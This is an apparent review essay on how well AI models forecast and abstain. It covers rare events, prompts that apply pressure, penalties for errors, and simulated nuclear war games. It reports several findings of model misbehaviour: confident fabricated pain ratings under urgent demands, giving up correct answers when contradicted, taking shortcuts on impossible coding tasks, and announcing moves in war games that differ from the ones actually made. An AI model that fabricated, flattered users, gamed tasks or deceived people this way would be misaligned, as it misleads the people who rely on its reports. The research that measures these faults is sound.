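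Models do much better as part of larger systems that search for evidence and combine several forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several such systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

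None of these headline results provides much evidence about rare events. In the 3,000-question test, forecasting the average rate for every question scores 0.216, which implies that the outcomes split roughly one-third to two-thirds. Prophet Arena includes many unlikely outcomes, since most teams have little chance of winning a championship, and OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when it gave a chance below 10%. But that group combines forecasts of 1 in 1,000 with forecasts of 1 in 12, and a model could confuse the two and still look well calibrated.

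Yes-or-no questions can also hide mistakes about how bad an event will be. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for ranges, including a value that the outcome had a 90% chance of staying below. For quantities whose growth accelerates and may then collapse, such as infections in an epidemic, more capable models made worse long-range forecasts, mainly because they set this upper value too high. In a strategy game, the more capable of these models scored better when the test used yes-or-no questions and the Brier score. When forecasting Brazilian inflation for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but then followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high.

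Whether forecasts appear too high or too low can depend on how error is measured. Merrill and colleagues found that very high forecasts worsened scores the most on historical measles outbreaks in the United States. Yet Lee and colleagues report that, twenty weeks ahead, actual cases exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82% of the time, so most forecasts were too low. Both findings can be true if a few of the remaining forecasts were far too high.

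### When forecasters disagree about extinction

People disagree widely about how likely the worst catastrophes are. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. For a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 9% and 20%, respectively.

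Waiting won't settle the disagreement about extinction. The superforecasters put humanity's chance of surviving to 2100 at 99%, and the experts put it at 94%. Survival would therefore favor the superforecasters' forecast by a ratio of only 1.05, which is almost no evidence.

Their record on other questions doesn't settle which group to trust about extinction either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate. Clearly better accuracy from one group would have been some reason to trust it about extinction too, if skill at forecasting the next three years carries over to the rest of the century. That's a big assumption, since forecasters get feedback on short-term questions and none on extinction.

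### Simulated disasters

Researchers can simulate as many disasters as they want. Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They paused fifteen cities at two dates each and ran each one forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. They took the share of runs in which an event such as a plane crash happened as its true probability. They then gave 24 models a written report on each city and asked for forecasts.

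On 940 questions where the true chance was 5% or less, the true chance averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. None did better than a constant forecast of 5%, though more capable models overestimated less. In a strategy game, the models' forecasts averaged between 13% and 34% for events with an average chance of 2%. If models like these advised officials, they would raise too many false alarms. That is usually safer than missing disasters, but officials may stop listening to them.

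Part of this overestimation may come from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose two cities look identical in the report, but hidden details give one a 2% chance of a crash and the other a 14% chance. A perfect reader of the report would say 8% for both. Only the first city counts as a rare-event question, so that reader appears to overestimate the chance of rare events by six points.

The number of questions in a prompt also affected the forecasts. In a test with eight of the models, forecasts for rare events were 15 points too high on average when each question had its own prompt, and 7 points too high when fifty questions shared one. The instructions included 0.65 as an example of how to write an answer, and GPT-5 Mini gave exactly 0.65 for about a quarter of the questions asked individually. Removing those answers didn't eliminate the difference. People in an emergency are likely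 to ask one question at a time, which is the format that produced the larger error.

Simulation largely solves the sample-size problem. An event that never happens in 1,000 runs could still have a chance of up to 0.3%, but 3,000 runs of one of these cities take less than six minutes. Relying on simulation assumes that models forecast real disasters about as well as simulated ones. The ranking of models in these simulations closely matched two leaderboards for real-world forecasting, but only weakly matched a third. A simulation also can only test forecasts against the risks its designers built in, such as plane crashes in Micropolis. Designers simulating a nuclear crisis would have to guess how often it leads to war, because nobody knows the real rate.

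### Near-misses, components and consistency

Near-misses are more common than disasters, and they come from the real world. Suppose a river rises above 3 metres in one year in 10 and above 4 metres in one year in 100. If the next metre is also ten times rarer, the river will rise above 5 metres in one year in 1,000, and a town can estimate that risk without having seen such a flood. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, provides more careful versions of this calculation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies it to AI models, scoring how close a model comes to failure on each task and extrapolating to worse cases.

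Extrapolating from near-misses to a disaster assumes that the disaster is a more extreme version of them. This assumption fails if a dam upstream bursts, because records of ordinary high water don't reflect that risk. People can also mistake a near-miss for proof that the safeguards work.

Another way to estimate a tiny probability is to split the event into more likely steps and estimate the chance of each. A 1 in 10,000 accident might require a pump to fail, which happens 1 time in 100, and then a backup pump to fail, which also happens 1 time in 100. A few hundred tests can give a rough estimate of each failure rate, whereas observing the whole accident would take tens of thousands. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach to estimating how often a language model will produce a particular harmful output, even when the chance is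 between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It splits the event into steps and multiplies the chance of each step given the ones before it.

Multiplying the two pumps' ordinary failure rates is valid only if they fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both, the risk is about eleven times the calculated figure. In the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, a single tsunami knocked out most of the plant's backup generators. The calculation also leaves out any route to the accident that nobody thought of, and in an unfamiliar crisis that route may be the important one.

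Forecasts can be checked for consistency without any outcomes. The chance of a pandemic within a year can't be higher than the chance within ten years, and the chances that a dam will hold and that it will fail must add up to 100%. The security officials Friedman studied failed a check like this when their paired answers added up to 110%. Yang and colleagues report that most models in Prophet Arena handled such relationships correctly.

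A failed consistency check proves that at least one forecast is wrong. A passed check is evidence of good calibration only if consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate, which is least certain for events that nobody has seen. If the true chance of a dam failing is 1%, a model that gives 0.1% for failure and 99.9% for survival is consistent but understates the risk of failure by a factor of ten.

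## Do pressure and costly errors change a model's confidence, or what it does with it?

An official who asks a model about a failing dam will word her question differently from a benchmark question. She may write that lives are at risk, that her superior wants a number now, or that a wrong answer would be a disaster. For a model, pressure means wording like this, an instruction that rules out "I don't know", or a stated penalty for mistakes. None of these involves stress hormones, so a model can resemble the people in the stress experiments only in its behaviour.

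Pressure could change the confidence a model states, or it could change only whether the model answers. In most tests so far, stated confidence has moved by only a few points, while rewording the same demand has sometimes shifted the share of questions a model answers from none to most. Stated penalties for errors, which should make a model more cautious, have often had almost no effect.

### A pain score from a sentence about a canoe

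When a model answers a question it should have declined, it is usually hard to rule out that it used some subtle clue. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026) avoids this problem by using recordings of 51 people who read neutral sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks", while holding one hand in cold or warm water. Every few sentences, the speakers also reported how much pain they felt. Seven models had to rate a speaker's pain from 1 to 10 using only the written transcript of one utterance.

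The speakers read the neutral sentences in random order, so the transcripts should contain no information about pain. De and Pavuluri checked this with a simple statistical classifier, trained on some speakers and tested on others. Using measurements of the voice, the classifier distinguished speakers in pain from the rest to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.62, but using the words it did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49.

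When asked neutrally, six of the models abstained on at least 99% of these transcripts, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, abstained on 91%. But when the speaker had said the rating aloud, every model copied it correctly at least about 94% of the time, with an ECE of at most 0.10.

De and Pavuluri then applied pressure, using one neutral transcript from each speaker. Three of their prompts were urgent demands, including one in which a physician needed a rating immediately and abstaining was "not an option". The table counts an answer as confident if the model gave it at least 70% confidence.

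| Model | Abstained, neutral request | Abstained, urgent demand (range over three phrasings) | Average confidence when it answered | Confident answers, share of urgent trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% (92–100%) | 17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 96% (90–100%) | 17% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 72% (29–100%) | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 59% (14–92%) | 63% | 15% |
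| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 57% (18–100%) | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 37% (29–45%) | 77% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 15% (0–45%) | 76% | 76% |

GPT-5.2 abstained every time under one phrasing, 18% of the time under another, and, inferring from its average, about 53% of the time under the third. A researcher who tried only one phrasing could have concluded that GPT-5.2 always resisted pressure or that it usually gave in.

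But giving in can still be reasonable. The prompt demanded a best estimate, and a model can provide one while using a very low confidence to warn the physician not to rely on it. When De and Pavuluri varied the patient's stated ethnicity, GPT-5.2's forced ratings were always 1. That was a sensible guess, since 1 was the true rating for 47% of all the recordings, and the model's average confidence of 27% may even have been too low.

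The same explanation does not account for the confidence of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. With no information in the words, even the best guess would be right only about 47% of the time, so their average confidence was at least 29 points too high. One transcript that read "10 inches" was given a pain score of 10 with complete confidence, apparently because of the number.

Which models fail depends on the kind of pressure, so De and Pavuluri's conclusion that confident fabrication is confined to these two smaller models is a little too simple. In another set of prompts, the user claimed to have listened to the recording and put the pain at about 8. GPT-4o mini then gave a confident rating in 42% of trials, Llama in 99% and Gemini in only 10%. This is a weaker test of fabrication, though, because someone who has heard the voice has evidence that the transcript lacks. A model that agreed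 with the user was ignoring its instructions to use only the transcript, but it wasn't inventing a number.

The neutral test showed no sign of a problem with Gemini, which had abstained on every transcript. It showed some sign of one with Llama, whose abstention rate fell from 91% to 58% when the prompt no longer said that abstaining was acceptable. None of the seven models is among today's leading ones, and the results come from a single set of recordings.

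### Praise, insults and urgency

The urgent demand combined a deadline, a physician's authority and a ban on abstaining, so the experiment can't show which of them worsened the results. Studies that vary only the tone suggest that tone has less effect than instructions.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put short insults, praise or irrelevant remarks before the questions they gave to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average stated confidence was 8.43 out of 10 without a remark, 8.61 after insults, 8.65 after irrelevant remarks and 8.81 after praise. Since irrelevant remarks raised confidence as much as insults did, most of the effect probably comes from having extra text in the prompt, though praise may add a little more.

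The remarks also weakened the correlation between stated confidence and token probability, from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Token probability is an imperfect guide to accuracy, so the drop doesn't show how much calibration suffered, but a rise in confidence caused by a remark about a toaster doesn't reflect better judgment. Telling the models to match their stated confidence to their internal probabilities made no clear difference.

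Repeated argument can have a larger effect in the opposite direction. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracked models' confidence while a user tried to talk them out of their answers over several rounds. When a model changed its answer, its confidence had started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fallen each round until then. Models were more likely to change answers they were less confident in at the start. Asking for a confidence score with each answer made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. An anxious minister who keeps challenging a model's answer may therefore lower its confidence without giving it any new evidence.

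Emotional wording can also change what a model does, though the study described here did not measure the model's confidence. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four impossible programming tasks, such as adding up a list of any length in a fixed amount of time. After its first attempt, the model received one of eight follow-up messages, with 20 runs per message.

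| Follow-up message | Admitted the task was impossible | Mentioned a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| System down, every minute costs users | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Project will be cut if this fails | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Others managed this easily | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Senior leaders are watching | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Narrow shortcut is acceptable | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

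In a separate run, a larger version of the model replied honestly 15 times out of 20 to the calm message and twice to the message that allowed a shortcut.

This evidence is limited. The calm message told the model that nobody could meet the constraint honestly, which gave away the right reply. Usman also counted keywords instead of having people judge the answers, and ran each message only 20 times. The clearest result is that explicit permission to cheat produced far more talk of shortcuts than urgency, threats or shame did. Similarly, the urgent demand for a pain score may have had its effect mainly by forbidding the right answer.

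### Twelve ways to contradict a model

How often a model gives up a correct answer when contradicted can depend as much on the wording of the contradiction as on the model. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took questions that three small models had answered correctly in two different wordings, contradicted the models with a specific false answer, and counted how often they adopted it. Two of the researchers independently wrote six contradictions each, and they compared all twelve with a standard script.

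On average, the new contradictions produced fewer false answers than the standard script, by 13 percentage points in a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 and by 22 and 29 points in the other two models. In the Qwen model, individual contradictions ranged from 22 points below the script to 8 points above it. With only 36 questions, that means between eight fewer false answers and three more. A benchmark that used only the standard script would have overstated how often all three models give false answers when contradicted.

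Pressure can also affect a model's answers after it stops. In 46 cases where Llama 3.2 3B had adopted a false answer, Dutta and colleagues asked the original question again. The model got 16 right when the whole argument was still in the conversation and 42 right when they replaced the argument with a neutral acknowledgement. The other two models showed no clear difference. An emergency team could ask a model an important question again in a new conversation, but it would need to include any real new information. Dutta and colleagues tested a rule that re-asked the question from scratch whenever an answer changed. In 200 separate cases where the user's correction was true, the rule cut the number of right answers from 163 to zero because it discarded the correction.

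The way a prompt expresses a probability can change a model's advice, even when the odds are the same, as with a 90% chance of survival and a 10% chance of death. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 high-stakes scenarios about subjects such as health, money and legal rights, describing the same odds as gains or as losses. The change of wording altered the type of recommendation in 32% of cases. Most of these changes involved uncertain advice, and direct reversals were less common. Putting the probabilities into a standard form first made the advice much more consistent.

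### What a penalty should change

A cost is different from a tone of voice, because it gives a model a good reason to act differently. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns nothing. If c is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × L = c × (1 + L) − L.

This is at least zero when

c ≥ L / (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Confidence needed to answer |
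|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

The same rule underlies Kalai and colleagues' proposed exams, which state the threshold directly, and the mayor's decision about evacuating the town.

As with the dam, higher stakes should change the decision but not the probability, so a higher penalty for errors should make a model abstain more often without changing its stated confidence.

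### Penalties with almost no effect

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this rule with a framework called RiskEval. They told ten models how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would be scored, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer up to 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard academic questions, and from sets of graduate-level science questions and school maths problems. The prompt gave the penalty but not the threshold, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves.

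Stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose, which is appropriate. But the abstention rate barely changed either, and the models still answered almost every question. At a penalty of 100, a model that is 95% sure of an answer should expect to lose about four points by answering. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models' average confidence was between 51% and 94%, so by their own estimates they should have abstained on most questions.

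Wang and colleagues then enforced the rule themselves, replacing a model's answer with an abstention whenever its stated confidence was below the threshold. These are some of the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. To make different penalties comparable, the scores are divided by 1 + L, so a model that always abstains gets 0 and one that is always wrong gets close to −1.

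| Model | Average confidence | ECE | Score, own decisions | Score, rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The rule cut the losses of all ten models, but their scores were all still below zero, so a program that always abstained would have beaten every model even with the rule enforced. Wang and colleagues take the smaller losses as evidence that the models' confidence was useful and that the models failed to use it, which is too generous on these questions. GPT-5 nano gained the most mainly because its confidence was so low that the rule stopped nearly all its answers. ECE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85 across the ten models, and a rule that requires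 99% confidence can't filter out wrong answers given with 99% confidence.

On the science questions, where confidence was better calibrated, the enforced rule brought most models close to zero and three of them slightly above it. On the maths problems, there was little room for improvement, and GPT-5 nano did slightly worse with the rule because it was underconfident, so the rule discarded right answers.

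The design may have discouraged abstention. Its main prompt mentioned abstaining in the scoring rule but then told the model to provide its best answer. A second version added an instruction to abstain when the model wasn't confident enough. This made almost no difference, which suggests the models hadn't simply missed the option. But the second version still asked for a best answer first.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

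*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* seems to contradict RiskEval, which was published two months earlier. It describes four experiments with a thousand factual questions, each with four possible answers.

The models first answered every question, and the researchers recorded their stated confidence and their token probabilities, corrected by temperature scaling. The models then got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt that included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77%. Confidence was a far better predictor of abstention than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information.

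In the third experiment, the researchers tested whether confidence causally affects abstention. They changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence answers. The model abstained 28% of the time without any change, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

This shows that something inside the model controls abstention, but doesn't establish that it is confidence. To find the direction, the researchers ranked answers by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability of abstaining. The direction may therefore partly represent the tendency to abstain, and changing that tendency would change how often the model abstains. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from probability moving between abstaining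 and answering. Their measure of that movement also includes the probability of abstaining, so the estimate doesn't rule out this possibility.

In the fourth experiment, the prompt gave the threshold directly: answer only if you are more than T% confident. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, though not at the right points. The researchers' fitted formula puts its break-even threshold at

1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

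When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold up to 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. It was too cautious, unlike the models in RiskEval, which were too bold.

Abstaining also removed fewer errors than it could have. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64% on all the questions to 69% on those it chose to answer. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.90 for its token-based confidence. If that figure is right, answering only the 43% of questions where this confidence was highest should have given an accuracy of over 90%. Gemma's results were weaker still. When the push towards high confidence raised the share of questions it answered from 34% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59% to 54%, which means many of the answers it had withheld were right.

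Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after researchers controlled for token probability, but it was worse at identifying right answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would abstain than of whether it was right. A user who sees a stated 90% may learn more about whether the model will commit to an answer than about whether the answer is true.

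### Do the two findings conflict?

The results mostly don't conflict, because the studies test different things. A model's confidence can determine which questions it declines even if the stakes don't affect how many it declines. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 40%, whatever the penalty. It would do well in the second of the four experiments, because its decisions follow its confidence perfectly. But it would fail RiskEval, because its abstention rate would be the same at a penalty of 1 as at a penalty of 100.

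Wang and colleagues go too far when they describe confidence and decisions as decoupled, because a model that almost never abstains provides little evidence about what drives its abstentions. The causal evidence has the opposite limitation, since it comes from experiments with models and prompts that produced plenty of abstentions. Those experiments left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions. The threshold prompt used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The experimenters then tried twenty rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

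There is still disagreement about whether models respond to a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, helps explain it by separating the effect of offering the option to abstain from the effect of the threshold. Moon tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should increase abstention, but it reduced abstention by less than one point with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at a low threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which no consistent rule would allow.

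Moon also tested whether the models failed only because they lacked the probability that their answers were correct. The prompt gave each model its own answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to answer or abstain. Even with both numbers, the models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Larger models do better. Moon reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as the threshold rose, as GPT-4o did. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than if they had always abstained. The evidence suggests that confidence influences whether a model abstains and that some larger models also adjust to an explicit threshold, but that none of those tested applies it accurately. Stating only a penalty, so that the model has to work out the threshold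 itself, seems to have even less effect, although no experiment has compared the two instructions in the same models.

A model should decline the pain transcripts because nobody could answer them, whereas it should decline a RiskEval question, which has a known answer, because its own answer might be wrong. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that recognizing these two situations takes separate abilities in models with up to 14 billion parameters. A score for whether a question could be answered did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.2's perfect record on the neutral pain transcripts is therefore weak evidence that it would hold back a doubtful diagnosis.

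An emergency team would do better to ask for a probability and apply its own threshold than to tell a model to be careful. But the probability has to be accurate, and correcting it on familiar questions may not be enough. Moon corrected the models' P(True) scores using one set of trivia questions, then applied a 75% threshold on another set. This method scored worse than adding the line about "I abstain". Meyer and colleagues recommend using confidence to decide which claims to check first, not as a guarantee that a claim is true. Using confidence to order the checks is safer because it only has to rank the claims well.

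### When silence is costly too

RiskEval treats abstaining as free. In an emergency it often isn't, because the patient still needs treatment and the mayor still has to decide about the town. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, add a cost C for declining a question that the model could have answered. Answering is then worthwhile when

c − (1 − c) × L ≥ −C, so c ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

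Suppose a doctor asks a model which poison a patient has swallowed. The wrong antidote would do ten times as much harm as the right one would do good, and giving no advice would do eight times as much. The model should then answer if its chance of being right is above (10 − 8) / 11, or about 18%. If giving no advice did no harm, the threshold would be 91%. An answer with a 30% chance of being right should therefore be given only in the first case. A model can't apply the right threshold unless someone tells it what will happen if it doesn't answer.

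Lei and colleagues tested twenty recent models on 15,000 questions. Half of the questions called for a refusal because they lacked the information needed for an answer or had some other flaw. Other language models estimated how harmful a mistake on each question would be. More accurate models didn't always get better overall scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5 scored almost the same overall, although Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 61%. GPT-5 refused 80% of the questions that called for a refusal, while Sol refused only 62%.

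The study also includes something like a deadline, since a user in a hurry can turn off a model's reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning | Answerable questions, correct | Unanswerable questions, refused | Overall score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Off | 61% | 79% | 0.70 |
| | High | 77% | 63% | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Off | 58% | 86% | 0.73 |
| | On | 76% | 68% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | Off | 68% | 85% | 0.77 |
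| | On | 75% | 76% | 0.77 |
| MiMo V2.5 | Off | 60% | 82% | 0.75 |
| | On | 74% | 58% | 0.69 |

Without reasoning, all four models got fewer answers right but refused more of the questions they should have refused. The drop in accuracy differs from the result for the nurses with 20 seconds per case, whose accuracy didn't fall. The increase in refusals fits the finding in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason made them abstain less. This agreement isn't surprising, because Lei and colleagues took their unanswerable questions from that benchmark.

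A hospital can't decide from the overall scores alone whether to turn reasoning off to save time, because the scores depend on the harm estimates and on a fixed penalty of 2 for each needless refusal. If most of its questions have answers and failing to answer is dangerous, the extra right answers are probably worth the wait. But more reasoning could make the model's advice worse if the main danger is a confident answer to a question nobody can answer yet, as in the first days of a new disease.

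## What do simulated and real crises show about models' forecasts?

Leaders in a crisis have to predict opponents who react to their decisions and are trying to predict them too. Two studies from early 2026 come closer to this situation than any set of separate questions. In one, models forecast each other's moves in a simulated nuclear crisis. In the other, models used the news to make forecasts about a real war.

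The simulation didn't test whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy, but the results from the real war allow a rough check. Confidence was about right on average, but the models were no less confident on the kind of question they most often got wrong.

### A ladder with uneven steps

Researchers simulate nuclear crises because real ones are rare. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) counts only a handful of crises since 1945 in which anyone might plausibly have used a nuclear weapon, too few for forecasters to learn from.

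In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers against each other or copies of themselves, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its own abilities. It then predicted the opponent's next move and rated its confidence in the prediction as high, medium or low. Finally, it announced a move and chose its real one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time.

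The models chose from 30 moves, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each move a number of points, which the models never saw. These are some of them:

| Points | Move |
|---|---|
| 10 | Recall the ambassador |
| 50 | Border incursions |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 250 | Nuclear test or remote detonation as a demonstration |
| 350 | Threaten the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons |
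| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 850 | Threaten major cities with nuclear weapons |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and other cities |

The average miss is the average distance in points between the predicted move and the actual one.

| Model | Forecasts | Average miss | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
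| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 | 51% | 8% |

A miss of 85 points is hard to interpret because the scale's steps are uneven. It is nearly the distance from recalling an ambassador to all-out conventional war, but less than the step from a nuclear threat to a nuclear strike. Payne also counts a forecast within 50 points as exact, so a forecast of border incursions would count as exact even if all-out conventional war followed.

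The last column matters most in a crisis, but it makes the models' forecasts look better than they were. A forecast could be 200 points too low only when the opponent made a nuclear move, because no conventional move is high enough on the ladder. Payne's counts imply at most about 310 nuclear moves, including threats and demonstrations. The models badly underestimated roughly 56 of them, or at least one in six.

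GPT-5.2 overestimated restraint by 43 points on average, while Gemini underestimated it by 55. Claude's average error was close to zero, but only because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

The figures don't reliably show which model forecasts best, because the models faced different opponents. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns, which made large misses unlikely. If its average miss in that game was 30 points, its average in its other games was about 124. Payne also doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move.

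### Naming the danger and predicting restraint

Some of the worst forecasts came just before a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12. It wrote that GPT-5.2's "desperation may override those constraints" on using nuclear weapons, but predicted only a nuclear demonstration. Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. On the last turn of another game, Claude noted that for five turns GPT-5.2 had done exactly what it announced. Claude predicted another conventional assault, but GPT-5.2 used a tactical nuclear weapon.

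Gemini made similar mistakes. In one game, it wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, then predicted a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, but the simulation, which sometimes raised nuclear moves by one to three steps to represent accidents, turned it into all-out nuclear war. Gemini was therefore right to expect a threat, but it expected a much smaller one. In another game, Gemini predicted all-out conventional war. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident again turned into all-out nuclear war. Even without the accident, Gemini's forecast was 625 points too low.

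Payne's conclusion that the models recognized the danger but couldn't incorporate it into their forecasts may be true, but these examples don't prove it, because each forecast had to name a single move. If a model assigned a 30% chance to a nuclear strike and a 70% chance to another conventional assault, it should have predicted the assault, even though that prediction would be wrong three times in ten. The forecast would then omit the 30% chance of a nuclear strike, which a government would want to know about.

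The confidence ratings could have helped, since a low-confidence forecast of restraint can serve as a warning. But Payne doesn't compare the ratings with the size of the misses, so the study didn't measure calibration. Researchers could use the published results to check whether high-confidence forecasts missed by less, which would test discrimination. Measuring calibration would require confidence ratings in percentages, because nobody has said how often a forecast with "high" confidence should be right.

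It isn't clear that forecasts were worse under deadlines. Payne describes the models as generally accurate in open-ended games and sometimes disastrously wrong under deadlines. The main text presents the average forecast errors as results from the open-ended games, but the appendix gives the same figures for the whole tournament, and the number of forecasts matches the whole tournament. Payne gives no separate averages for games with deadlines, so the claim depends on selected examples.

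While playing against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and that its intellectual approach could make it overconfident. On the same turn, it threatened the other side's cities. Payne suggests that Claude's faith in its own analysis encouraged it to take the risk. But the admission may have been part of the role, because the prompt required Claude to assess its own abilities every turn, and one of the two leaders it could play had a biography describing an "intellectual approach to strategy". If the admission was sincere, Claude should have given, for example, a higher probability of retaliation, but the models didn't give such numbers.

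### What the deadlines changed

GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with deadlines. Its typical peak move rose from 175 points in the open-ended games to 900 in those with deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so time pressure may not explain all of the difference. Those scenarios also raised the stakes. In one, failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and in another, defeat would end the independence of the model's nation.

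The rules gave the models another reason to escalate late. The side that made the more aggressive move usually gained territory, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The opponent could not retaliate after the last turn, so a nuclear strike was then a sensible way to win the game, though it would be terrible policy for a real country. A good forecaster who understood these rules should have expected more aggression at the end.

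Twenty-one games is also a very small sample. Claude and GPT-5.2 met in only three games with deadlines. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident and once because Gemini chose it. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* makes a mock headline of these three cases to show how misleading such counts can be. No people played the same games, so nobody knows whether a human leader would have predicted GPT-5.2's last-minute moves better.

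### Forecasting a real war

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tests models on a conflict that began after their training had ended, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The researchers picked eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions, such as whether Iran would retaliate and whether the United Kingdom would join the war.

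For each question, five models received news published before that moment and had to analyse the situation and give a probability. The pool of articles grew from 158 to 1,787, and the researchers kept the contradictions and repetition a real analyst would find. The evidence was much richer than what Nemkova gave the models for neglected conflicts. The researchers then checked what had happened by the time of writing, at least a week after each question.

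They scored each answer as 1 minus the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and the average was 0.72. They call this calibration consistency, but the score doesn't measure calibration, and it rewards exaggeration. Someone who correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.58 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%.

Li and colleagues also published the score for every question, which makes it possible to calculate the standard measures. A score above 0.5 means the model was on the right side of 50%, and the size of the score shows how confident it was. Confidence here is the probability a model gave to the outcome it thought more likely. An answer of exactly 50% counts as half right.

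| Model | Published score | Average confidence | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.75 | 84% | 83% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.75 | 83% | 83% | 0.12 |
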